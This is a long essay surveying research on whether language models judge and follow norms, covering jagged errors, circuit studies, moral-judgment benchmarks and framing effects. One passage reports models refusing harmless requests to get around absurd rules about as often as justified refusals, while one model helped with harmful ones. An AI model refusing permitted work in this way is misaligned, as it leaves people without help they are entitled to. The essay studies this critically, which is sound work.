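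Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. Every error halves, but the largest error on a long span is still four times the largest error on a short one, and 80% of the distance users travel is still on long spans. Gans uses this to explain why better models keep producing surprising failures. It is also compatible with Gemini's falling index, because the index measures differences between scores, which shrink when all errors halve even though the ratio between the errors stays the same.

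The model also explains why jaggedness is such a nuisance. Users who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, so they benefit from an AI that would be too risky to use blindly. Other users have to learn by experience where the AI is reliable, which may take a long time.

If Gans is right, a model's grasp of a norm depends on how well its training covered similar cases. Its chess mistakes would then be evidence about its grasp of norms only if chess positions were similar to moral problems, which seems unlikely. But Gans assumes that the AI always makes the best guess its data allow, and this isn't always true. Datta and colleagues could read the correct letter count from inside small models that then gave the wrong answer.

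#### Learning only what the task needs

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested where such failures come from by training small networks on a game with two layers. The setup was simple enough for the experimenter to know every right answer. In each round, a network reads a board with four weights spread over five slots. The total in the first slot makes the board low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The mode then sets the odds for the next board's category, which the network must predict.

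The networks learned the lower layer of the game mostly where the upper layer required it. A network needs only the first of the five totals to predict well. After training, a simple probe could read that total from the network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four totals, the probe's success fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a version of the game that used all five totals, all five became readable.

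The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But on some specially constructed sequences, their predicted probabilities were off by up to the full difference between the two modes, about as much as if they had the mode wrong. In a later round of training, nearly all the boards that networks misclassified had totals close to the cutoffs between categories. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed these failures.

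Gaps in the training data cannot explain all of Tsiokos's results. Some networks had also learned to calculate the totals as a separate output. When Tsiokos fed that output into the prediction, without changing the training data, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks given the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value misread at most two of 24,435 boards, while networks given the same totals as ordinary numbers misread between 10 and 317.

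Networks could also lose what they had learned. Tsiokos took networks that calculated the totals perfectly on 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update with a standard training method, the networks got between 5 and 518 of the sequences right. If larger models behave similarly, training for one purpose could damage an ability learned earlier, including a grasp of some norm.

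That assumption is very uncertain, because the networks had about 40,000 parameters, the experiment used one family of games, and each condition had only three runs. The account also doesn't explain 19 of the 42 failures on individual sequences that Tsiokos examined.

#### A different picture of the world

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people learn by acting in the world, with bodies, curiosity and concern for the consequences, while language models begin by predicting text. She says their odd errors show that whatever internal models of the world they have "are not like ours".

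In one of Mitchell's examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems. For instance, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190 regardless of their size, but the models did substantially worse on problems like this than on the original versions. Mitchell also describes a network that was good at recognizing malignant skin lesions partly because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, which no doctor would accept as a reason for the diagnosis.

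These examples support the claim that models and people solve problems differently. They do not establish Marcus's diagnosis of the chess errors, that models have no world model at all, and Mitchell's wording leaves that question open. Her explanation is also less specific than Gans's or Tsiokos's. Almost any pattern of errors is compatible with "different from ours", so her explanation helps little in predicting which tasks a model will fail next.

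Mitchell shares much of Marcus's scepticism about language models, but one of her observations counts against his premise. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in models. If she is right, a failure at chess is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's. She supports the observation with examples, but showing how far it is true would require comparing scores across many models.

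### Do the assumptions of neuropsychology fit models?

Neuropsychologists assume that the mind has independent components, that damage to one does not reorganize the rest, and that everyone shares the same structure. These assumptions apply differently to language models.

A model that miscounts letters usually does so because its training never fully produced the ability, not because it lost it. In this respect it is more like B.W., the boy born with a brain malformation, than like EVR, who had already learned to behave well when he had his operation. The model's failures can't reveal the structure of an earlier, healthy version because no such version existed.

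Researchers can, however, create such a version by damaging a working model. A network's connection strengths stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so the remaining parts cannot reorganize as a patient's brain can in the months or years before testing. Researchers can also undo the damage, or damage different parts in different copies of the model. The copies start out identical, so the assumption of a shared structure holds exactly within a single model.

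Suppose one language model played chess well and judged norms badly, while another did the reverse. This would refute the claim that success at one requires success at the other, but it would not show that either model has separate components for the two abilities. The patients HM and KF are supposed to show that human memory has separate components, but the same inference fails between models. Even if developers build two models to the same plan, the plan does not assign any part of the network to chess or to judging norms. Training determines what the parts do, and may do so differently each time.

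Damaging a model by setting part of its activity to zero can mislead researchers about what that part does. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this objection to earlier studies that claimed to have found a language region in models. They argue that activity is rarely zero in normal operation, so the rest of the network receives signals unlike those it received in training. The network may then fail at everything, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the missing part was essential to the task. A safer method is to replace the activity with what the same part produces for a similar sentence.

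### Grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues used that method to test whether models separate language from thought, as many neuroscientists believe the brain does. They relied on Kyle Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, for example by making verbs agree with their subjects. Functional competence is using language to do things, such as reasoning, recalling facts and keeping track of a situation.

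A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that had to carry activity from the plural version for the model to keep preferring "are" while the rest of the network carried activity from the singular version. They required each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance, and on average the circuits contained between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

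They found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters, then compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task performance. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task performance measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model does on fully altered input, and 1 means it does as well as the whole model.

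| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The formal circuits hardly overlap with one another, although they should overlap heavily if models had a single language module. The second measure gives some support to a division between language and thought, because circuits do better on tasks of their own kind, and the formal tasks grouped together when Hanna and colleagues sorted tasks by similarity. But even on this measure, the circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. Models seem to have many narrow, weakly grouped mechanisms rather than one large system for language and another for thought.

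Three of the functional tasks required a model to keep track of a situation, such as which object was in which box. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.27, among the highest in the study. Chess also requires state tracking, so a model's chess errors may be better evidence about other state-tracking tasks than about tasks in general. Hanna and colleagues also compared the circuit for simple sums with the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one. They tested this in only one model, and the overlap was not especially strong.

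These results come from small models that had not been trained to act as assistants. Hanna and colleagues expect that training to change little, but they did not test this. They also chose tasks that the models did well, because a circuit for a task cannot be found in a model that fails it. They therefore left out social reasoning, which is unfortunate because it is the closest of Mahowald's categories to judging norms.

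### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) asked a related question in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* by looking at where different inputs end up inside a model. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. They gave three models of seven to nine billion parameters ordinary sentences in five languages, factual questions with numerical answers, and short equations in digits or words. They then tested whether a simple classifier could separate the language points from the arithmetic points.

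In Gemma 2, it succeeded every time at every layer after the initial embeddings. Some of the equations were written in words, so the difference between digits and letters cannot explain this. At first, this looks like a clean separation between language and arithmetic.

But the classifier was equally successful at separating equations in digits from the same equations in words. If perfect separation proved separate abilities, "3 × 1 − 2" and "three times one minus two" would also require different abilities. The result shows that the model represents a difference between the inputs, but it could still use the same machinery to do the arithmetic for both.

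Kisako and colleagues found that word problems formed a cluster of their own, which the classifier always put on the language side, although they had expected a model to read a word problem in its language region and then calculate in its arithmetic region. The arithmetic region for simple equations may therefore play no part in solving word problems. The researchers suggest that models have many arithmetic regions for different formats, but they acknowledge that only an intervention could confirm this, by damaging a model's arithmetic without harming its fluency, or the reverse.

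### A damaged model beside patients with aphasia

In the most direct comparison with brain damage, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (November 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues added random noise to the connections of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe pictures. The model made about 37 million attempts to name 175 pictures, under different kinds and degrees of damage. They compared its answers with those of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke.

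Yang and colleagues based their main predictions on the model's design. People choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA also chooses among words, but it produces text, so it never assembles sounds. They therefore expected it to resemble the patients in errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not in errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

Yang and colleagues sorted the answers into eight categories, including correct ones, and checked whether the same pictures produced the same kinds of answer. The pictures did so for six categories, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were too small to distinguish from zero for the other two categories, which were real words that sound like the target (0.11) and invented words unrelated to it (0.08). The researchers had predicted the results for these two categories and for four of the other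 six, and had made no prediction for the remaining two.

The successful prediction is good evidence that a missing component can leave a recognizable gap in a model's errors. The six positive correlations, which show that the patients and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult, are harder to interpret. Both had difficulty with "stethoscope" and "microscope", perhaps only because these words are less common than "ball". The patients' most common type of error, excluding failures to respond, never matched the model's. Failing the same items is therefore weak evidence that a model and a person fail for the same reason.

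It is also unclear how far the result extends to other models. Roughly the same pictures were difficult for four smaller models as for the patients, but the correlations were weaker (0.21 to 0.27). Yang and colleagues write in one place that these tests cannot show whether the split between meaning and sound depends on a model's size, but in another that the tests establish the need for a large model. The first statement is safer because the smaller models ran on different software.

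### What separation would prove about norms

If researchers found completely separate circuits for chess and for judging norms, damage to the chess circuit would leave the norm circuit intact, and a model could in principle be very bad at chess and still excellent at judging norms. That would refute the idea that both depend on a single rule-following ability. The overlaps that Hanna and colleagues measured already make such an ability less plausible, at least in small models.

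Chess ability and the ability to follow norms could improve together across models even if they used separate circuits, because a developer with more computing power and better data might improve both. Chess scores could then predict scores on norms without either ability depending on the other. If the two abilities shared circuits, a model could still fail at one and not the other, since it may use the same circuits well on familiar inputs and badly on strange ones.

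Narrow mechanisms make it less likely that a failure at chess or spelling reflects a general defect, but they can also make norms harder to teach. If a model handles "1 + 2" in one region and a story about John's books in another, it may also handle a question about honesty differently from a sales task in which honesty matters. Good answers to the question would then be weak evidence that the model will be honest in the task.

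## How well do models judge what norms require?

The best models of 2025 predicted how Americans judge everyday behaviour more accurately than almost any individual American did. Their analyses of moral problems also compare well with people's, although the tests of moral reasoning are less reliable. These results measure judgments about norms directly, so they are better evidence than performance at chess or spelling. It is still unclear whether models reach their verdicts because of the considerations that make an act right or wrong, or by imitating what people have written about similar cases.

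### Everyday norms

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and singing, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They asked 555 people from the United States to rate 50 scenarios each, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models then predicted the average rating of every scenario, and the researchers compared each model's typical error with each participant's typical distance from the average.

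| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat using whole numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer one, because participants could give only whole numbers. Even so, the models had an easier task, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine, but knows that most people disapprove, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they believe the shared norm is. That is plausible for etiquette, but they agree that future studies could ask people to predict the average too.

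The models often made the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Mumbling is generally frowned on, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four rated reading in church as less acceptable than people did, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at about 2 points, while people rated it at 7.9.

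Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. The noise in the human averages is common to every model's error, but at its reported size it would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Models from different developers would therefore catch fewer of one another's mistakes about norms than if their errors were independent.

GPT-5 beat almost 98% of the participants. Yet Acher used a prepared sequence of four moves to get it to play an illegal chess move, and Rabe and colleagues got ChatGPT 5 to miscount letters later the same year. This combination of success and failure refutes the claim that a model that makes such mistakes cannot know everyday norms. It shows nothing more, since chess may simply be harder than etiquette.

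### Moral reasoning

Moral problems are harder to score than etiquette because there is often no consensus to predict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had six models and members of the public analyse short cases in steps: pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

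On 12 cases from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five steps, and GPT-4o did better at four. On 12 new cases that included irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model were worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. The gaps were modest. Judges would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58% of the time on the old cases, and Claude's about 41% of the time on the new ones. The comparison favoured the people, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but each model's first answer.

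Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and judges rated their answers no higher than the public's. Either training in philosophy does not help with such cases, or ordinary readers cannot recognize when it does. In the second case, their ratings of models are also weak evidence of how well models judge what norms require.

In the best-known comparison with an expert, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer an AI's reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. But a fluent, thorough style can make reasoning seem expert. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on *Discerning What Matters*, explains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that he now doubts such ratings because length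 and style often sway them.

Scoring answers against expert checklists depends less on readers' impressions. *MOREBENCH* (2025) has checklists written by philosophers for 1,000 moral cases, and leading models' answers covered only about 60–75% of the listed points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, considered this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, which need not mention everything relevant. When they had models write checklists for 100 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with 70.9% in its essays.

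However, Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. A test on which a weak model beats a strong one may mostly reward long lists. The models' checklists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' did. Zhu and Lazar count this in the models' favour, but some of the extra points could be padding. It would help to know how much of one philosopher's checklist another philosopher would cover. Zhu and Lazar's criticism of the original scores is more convincing, because 44% of the philosophers' criteria were not general enough by the benchmark's own standard, and rewriting them raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average.

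Lazar's group has also revisited its finding about irrelevant details. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases with and without distracting material. The models listed much the same moral features both times. The test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same feature twice would also pass.

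Models do worse at recognizing when a rule should not be obeyed. Lazar describes a study in which users wanted help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, and helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as they refused requests where refusal was justified. Grok helped with most requests of both kinds, including many harmful ones, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart. Lazar attributes the failures to the models' later training, not a lack of ability. A refusal doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model could judge a rule absurd and still refuse to help someone break it.

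### Detecting moral content

The most pessimistic result comes from a simpler task. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell which of these concerns a Twitter or Reddit post expressed. They compared the models with a much smaller network that they had trained on posts labelled by people. Two error rates matter here:

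false positive rate = posts wrongly marked / all posts without the concern

false negative rate = posts wrongly passed over / all posts with the concern

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts appeal to loyalty, and a model marks 40 of them along with 90 of the other 900. Its false negative rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 10%. It classifies 85% of the posts correctly, but a model that never marked anything would classify 90% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide.

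On Reddit posts, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 53.5% of the appeals to loyalty and OpenAI's o4-mini missed 80.1%. The small classifier missed 20.2% or 36.1%, depending on how readily it marked posts, but it had learned from labels produced the same way as the test labels. When the researchers trained it on Twitter posts and tested it on Reddit posts, its combined score for loyalty was 0.39, slightly below Claude's 0.40, though it still scored higher on authority, fairness and sanctity.

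The larger problem is how the study defined the right answer. It counted a post as an appeal to loyalty if even one annotator had marked it as one, so it treated every annotator's false alarm as correct. About a month later, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, instead estimated each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement among annotators, and gave more weight to the reliable ones. This reversed the earlier conclusion. On average, models missed 19.4% of moral content and people missed 52.7%, while the false positive rates were 16.1% for models and 10.1% for people.

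Their estimates show how many errors the old rule could introduce. For loyalty on Reddit, the average annotator missed 52.4% of real appeals and wrongly marked 5.4% of other posts. If three such annotators err independently, and 100 of 1,000 posts really appeal to loyalty, the rule will label about 86 of those 100 as appeals, along with about 138 of the other 900. A classifier that made no mistakes would then seem to miss 62% of the posts labeled as appeals.

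The two studies both tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Reddit posts:

| Concern | Missed, if one annotator's mark is enough | Missed, if annotators are weighted by reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Different prompts may explain part of the change, but a more elaborate prompt in the earlier study only reduced the miss rate for loyalty to 44.6%. The newer method also has a weakness, because annotators who share a blind spot will agree with one another and look reliable. The models did not outperform people on every task, scoring between 62% and 74% at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, while people averaged 75%.

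Neither study tests whether models can judge what a norm requires. Someone who understands the language can recognize that "Stand with our troops" appeals to loyalty without knowing when loyalty should give way to honesty.

### Could a correct verdict be imitation?

Models are trained on a vast amount of moral commentary, including discussions of the standard test cases, so a correct verdict may only repeat what people usually say. In a 2026 Nature paper, Haas, May and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter, performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

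The doubt matters less for etiquette than for morality. Whether it is rude to talk on the phone on a bus depends largely on what people there think, so someone who can predict their opinions can usually tell whether it is rude. But moral opinions can be mistaken. Kilov and colleagues (2025) compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their errors.

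Haas and colleagues want tests built from unfamiliar cases, designed so that guessing the expected answer leads a model astray. Each case should come in several versions, some with morally relevant changes and some with irrelevant ones. The account in UAB Reporter mentions lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, whatever the day of the week. A small test could extend that example:

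| Version | Should the verdict change? |
| --- | --- |
| A man lies to his wife about where he was | (starting case) |
| He lies on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| He lies because he is planning her surprise party | Yes, the lie becomes acceptable |
| He is planning the party, but she needs to know where he was to trace an infection | Yes, the lie is wrong again |

A model that merely associates lying with wrongdoing will fail the third version, and one that has learned that surprise parties excuse lies will fail the fourth. Passing a single set is weak evidence of competence. Suppose a competent model passes 90% of such sets and an imitator passes 60%. The competent model is only 1.5 times as likely to pass one set, but about 58 times as likely to pass ten independent sets in a row. Evaluators also need to vary the wording and format, since models sometimes give opposite answers to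 the same question in different formats.

A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than this pattern of verdicts, because models can easily justify either side. Lazar reports a test of whether models' judgments are consistent. Researchers took statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from less to more worth choosing. Models ordered the versions correctly about 97% of the time. They should also have chosen the better versions over an unrelated statement more often than the worse ones, but even the best models scored only 70–80% for consistency on this. Each win rate came from 20 comparisons, so some of the lapses are probably due to chance.

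May does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. But a model that kept passing new tests of this kind would meet the definition of grasping a norm. Calling its success imitation would then add little, unless the critic could name a kind of case where they would still expect it to fail.

Cultural differences are a further difficulty, and Haas and colleagues think developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort. Strimling and colleagues studied only American norms and warn that models may do worse on those of distant societies. Research cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. It suggests that training mostly on English text skews models towards Western values, and that the bias may persist even in multilingual models.

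### Moral concepts inside models

If a model only copied moral phrases, its internal activity might contain no organized moral concepts. Yu and colleagues looked for such concepts in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's activity on scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average activity on other scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They found that these directions separated Reddit posts in a way that matched human labels. Adding a direction to a model's activity as it answered shifted its moral judgments predictably.

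Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes to find a direction for each of six moral concerns, the usual five plus liberty, in three smaller models that had only learned to predict text. The moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore distinguished the concerns but also represented something the concerns share. That shared part could be morality, but Reblitz-Richardson has not ruled out emotional force.

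Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but the test could not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance 10% of the time. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters fitted to 64 example sentences, so its exact direction is uncertain.

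These findings are evidence against the crudest version of the imitation doubt, that models have only strings of moral words. They do not show that a model uses moral concepts when it reaches a verdict. A model could have moral information and not use it, just as Datta and colleagues' models did not use the correct letter counts they had. Yu and colleagues' intervention is better evidence because it shows that pushing a model along a direction can influence its judgments, but it does not show that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

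The probes also identify what a text is about, not what anyone ought to do. A model may represent both loyalty and honesty clearly and still misjudge whether someone should lie to the police to protect a friend.

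## Which surface details change a model's moral judgments?

A language model may change its verdict on a moral problem when someone retells the story without its Reddit slang, mentions the narrator's mood, or asks whether the model opposes an act instead of whether it approves. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, have much less effect. The largest effects occur in borderline cases and in small models, and some come more from the form of the answer than from the model's judgment. These weaknesses are better evidence about whether models can learn and follow norms than mistakes in counting letters are, because they affect moral judgment itself.

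### Counting flips

Researchers test whether wording affects a model's moral judgment by giving it a case, changing something that should make no difference, and counting how often the verdict flips. A model's output is partly random, so the verdict may also flip when someone repeats the same question, and researchers need to count those flips too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 100 dilemmas. When researchers repeat the identical questions, 6 verdicts flip. When they reword the questions in irrelevant ways, 24 flip. About 18 points are then due to the wording:

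24% − 6% = 18 percentage points

The subtraction is approximate, because chance can also undo a flip that the wording caused. If every verdict is yes or no and chance and wording act independently, the wording changes about 20 verdicts. The count also ignores direction. The model is erratic if 12 of the 24 flips go from guilty to innocent and 12 go the other way, but if all 24 go towards innocent, it has a bias that people could exploit.

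### Retelling the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran this test on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 variants of each post. Four other models then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answered that the post gave too little information.

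| Model | Flips after small edits | Flips after retelling | Flips after persuasive additions | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. They probably do affect verdicts slightly, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect is within the noise. The last column overstates the noise because it counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas the other columns compare one new verdict with the most common of the three. Measured the same way as the other columns, the noise would be roughly a third to two thirds as large.

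Retelling has a much larger effect. In one retelling, the narrator became "the main person", and 27.3% of verdicts flipped. The other stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3%. Subtracting the whole of the last column still leaves 13 to 20 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute these flips to narrative perspective, but the first-person retelling kept the same perspective and changed the question. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the flips may be reasonable.

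Some of the persuasive additions are also relevant evidence. A narrator who admits "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives the model a reason to blame them. Other additions are harder to defend as evidence. One man questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, although he had done the same thing.

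Verdicts flipped most often in close cases. Those that blamed both sides flipped 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed only the other party. Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault.

The set-up of the task also affected the verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The sample had equal numbers of posts from each of four kinds of verdict, so it contained more close calls than the forum does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to simple changes in how the options were labelled, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

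### Bad smells and bad moods

Some psychology experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in GPT-4.1 and three small models with three to four billion parameters. They put one of 30 short stories or 30 pictures before each moral question. Some were pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as a story about a foul smell.

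They measured changes in the probability of each answer instead of counting flips. Their figures are not comparable with flip rates, because a fall from 95% to 75% usually leaves the verdict the same, while a smaller fall from 55% to 45% changes which answer is more likely.

Putting an unpleasant story before a clear-cut moral question, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by an average of 29.7 percentage points. Most of that drop came from having any story before the question, since no model did more than about 9 points worse with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one. The story's mood mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. An unpleasant story raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared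 with a neutral one.

The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. This fits the finding by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues that newer models list much the same moral features with and without distracting material.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 contested situations from the same Reddit forum, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). Positive emotions raised the average rating from Qwen3 8B by 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. GPT-5.1's average changed by only +0.12 and −0.24.

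They also tested groups of claims with clearer answers. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. With a negative emotion added, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 3–4%, and some of those reversals might have come from run-to-run variation alone.

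Emotions are sometimes relevant, though. Some of the modified sentences began with "Out of" and an emotion, which gives the narrator a motive, and motives affect how people judge an act. Remorse made models more lenient, as it often makes people. Such shifts are weaker evidence of a fault than those caused by a foul smell.

### Answering "no" to both questions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates a bias toward answering "no" with the example of a user on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when the user asks whether to leave the call to help and when the user asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. It would then be advising the user to stay in the first case and to help in the second.

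In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Replacing neutral labels with yes/no answers in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

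The models in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) were already a generation old when it appeared. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on 20 dilemmas, collecting 1.35 million answers. Let p₊ be how often a model supports a course of action when "yes" is the supporting answer ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ how often it supports the same course when "no" is ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

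bias towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

For example, a hypothetical model might answer "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "no" to the second 80% of the time. Its bias is −0.5, a strong lean towards "no", and its stance is +0.1, slightly in favour. Anyone who asked only whether the model approved would conclude that it disapproved.

A model can lean towards "no" because of the word itself or because of its position among the printed options. Huang separated these causes by varying the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, where −1 is the strongest possible lean towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21.

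GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased when answering "yes" or "no", with a bias of −0.08. But when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that meant approving or opposing. An aversion to the word "yes" may have hidden this bias in the first version.

Huang also let models answer the dilemmas in their own words. The positions they gave closely matched their ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. So the models' judgments were fairly steady, but yes/no questions obscured this. A user who acts on the reply to a yes/no question can still be misled.

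Van Nuenen and Sachdeva seem to have found the opposite, because 55% of verdicts in their study changed when models replied in free form. But they gave the models only the story, without asking for a decision, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The rest were also hard to sort by verdict, and two people who tried agreed on only 66% of replies.

### "Should" and "should not"

A model that overlooked the word "not" in a prohibition might do what the rule forbids. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either the proposal that he should rob the store or the proposal that he should not.

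| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

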